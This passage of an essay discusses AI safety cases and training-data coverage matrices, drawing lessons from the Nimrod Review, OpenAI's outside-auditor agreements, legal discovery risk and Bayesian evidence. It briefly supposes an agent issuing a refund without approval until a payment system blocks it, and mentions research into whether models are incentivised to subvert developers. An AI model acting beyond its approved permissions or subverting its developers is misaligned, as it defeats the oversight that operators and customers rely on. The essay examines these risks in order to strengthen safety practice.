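Mowshowitz called the guidelines "a good aspirational list" and thought OpenAI would be far ahead of present practice if it followed them all. But he doubted that doing so would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried about the habit of enumerating risks. His worry applies even more strongly to a coverage matrix, which can only have rows for rules somebody has written down, so it won't have a row for a new way of causing harm that an agent finds.

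He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it. The shop could do the same with refunds. If the agent tries to issue a refund without approval and the payment system rejects it, the main claim of the safety case still holds, but the claim about the agent is false.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in XV230, a British military Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan. The fire killed all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

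BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review* called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". Most of those involved assumed from the aircraft's 30 years of flying that it was safe, so the safety case became a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise.

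*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes failures in the Nimrod safety case that are relevant to planning a coverage matrix. The project team had not properly closed off or mitigated 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft XV230. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

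The MCAS requirements were wrong, but the Nimrod team's main failure was not doing the work its documents were supposed to represent. An AI company could fail in the same way as the Nimrod team. Managers who already believe the model is well behaved may treat the matrix as a form to fill in and approve it with two-fifths of its cells unresolved. The engineers who read the model's transcripts every day might never see the matrix.

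Haddon-Cave also criticized auditors for checking the process instead of the substance. An auditor of a coverage matrix could make that mistake by confirming that every example has a tag and a reviewer's name, without reading any examples.

He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would look for ways the equipment might be unsafe. The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. A developer could adopt the idea by putting the empty and doubtful cells on the first page of its matrix and the coverage percentage further back.

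Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, that reconstructing the safety case a system should have had when it was new is counterproductive. By that reasoning, the staff responsible for a deployed model should spend their time finding out what it does wrong, and tag its old data only where that helps them fix something.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable, provided that the people who run the equipment help to write short ones and keep them current.

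### Who checks the records

QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case shows that appointing an independent adviser isn't enough. Someone who checks a matrix needs to choose the sample, read the examples, compare the hashes with the training logs, run separate tests, and be free to publish an unwelcome result.

OpenAI has begun to give outsiders some of this access. It signed agreements with four organizations on November 16, 2026, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, they can see training data, source code and intermediate versions of models. Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests and will have access to safety case documents.

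OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but considered them much weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. He also pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Auditing a clause matrix would be one such check.

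Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case program, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside their job mandates. They urge OpenAI to keep its promise about outside auditors and ask for clear rules on how staff may work with safety organizations. Whoever is right about the firings, an engineer who doesn't know what she may share will probably show an auditor the summary table but not the examples.

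Developers have good reasons for keeping some of the data private. Safety examples can contain customers' messages or details of weapons, and attackers could use a public table of thinly covered clauses to decide where to start. A developer could publish the counts for most clauses, keep those for the most dangerous ones private, and let auditors read the examples on the developer's computers. The public would have to trust the auditors, so it would matter who pays them and whether the developer can end their contract.

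### The legal risk of writing down a gap

Suppose Marlow's matrix had shown a zero for the clause on deleting accounts, and nobody had filled the gap before the agent deleted a customer's records. In an American lawsuit, the customer's lawyers could usually demand the matrix and use it to argue that Marlow knew about the gap and did nothing, which sounds worse to a court than not knowing. Finch would have no matrix to hand over.

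Marlow's lawyers might therefore advise the company not to make a matrix, or to have the legal department commission one so that the company can try to keep it confidential. Neither option helps the engineers, who need to see the gap to fix it.

But ignorance may not protect Finch for long. A court can ask what a careful company would have known, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems will require providers to look for data gaps that prevent compliance. As tagging becomes cheaper and more common, companies will find it harder to explain why they never checked.

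An entry can also reduce Marlow's risk if, besides the zero, it records the reason for the gap, the date someone noticed it and the deadline for new examples. That record would help Marlow if it met the deadline but hurt it otherwise. Haddon-Cave listed the unresolved 40% among the "particularly troubling" features of the Nimrod safety case, but leaving those risks out of the safety case would not have made the aircraft safer.

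Regulators could reduce the incentive to avoid keeping records. In American aviation, the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. An AI regulator could agree not to penalize a developer for gaps the developer records and closes within a fixed period. The protection shouldn't cover gaps left open, because companies could then list problems without fixing them.

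### Can a matrix confirm anything?

One view is that a coverage matrix can show that nobody wrote examples for a clause, but can't show that the model complies with it. The six premises support this view. An auditor needs only an accurate clause list and reliable tags to show that a trainable clause has no examples, but needs all six premises to infer compliance from a full cell.

An empty cell in a coverage matrix doesn't necessarily show missing effort, because a developer can leave it empty on purpose, and training on other clauses may carry over to it. The developer should have recorded the reason, and if it didn't, the empty cell is at least a failure to keep records.

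A full cell is some evidence that a model follows a clause. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model reliably follows a clause, and that 80% of reliably followed clauses have full cells, compared with 50% of other clauses. (Nobody has measured the real figures.) Finding a full cell should then raise the auditor's estimate from 50% to about 62%, while finding an empty cell should lower it to about 29%. With these figures, an empty cell changes the estimate almost twice as much as a full one.

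A good behavioral test would be much stronger evidence than a full matrix that a model is reliable. If 95% of reliable models pass the test and only 5% of unreliable ones do, a pass raises the estimated probability that a model is reliable from 50% to 95%. An auditor with time for only one check should therefore test the model.

The value of a full cell as evidence also depends on why developers fill it. If regulators began to accept full matrices as proof of compliance, careless developers would fill their cells too. Once 80% of unreliably followed clauses had full cells, the same share as reliably followed ones, an auditor who found a full cell would still estimate a 50% chance that the model follows the clause reliably.
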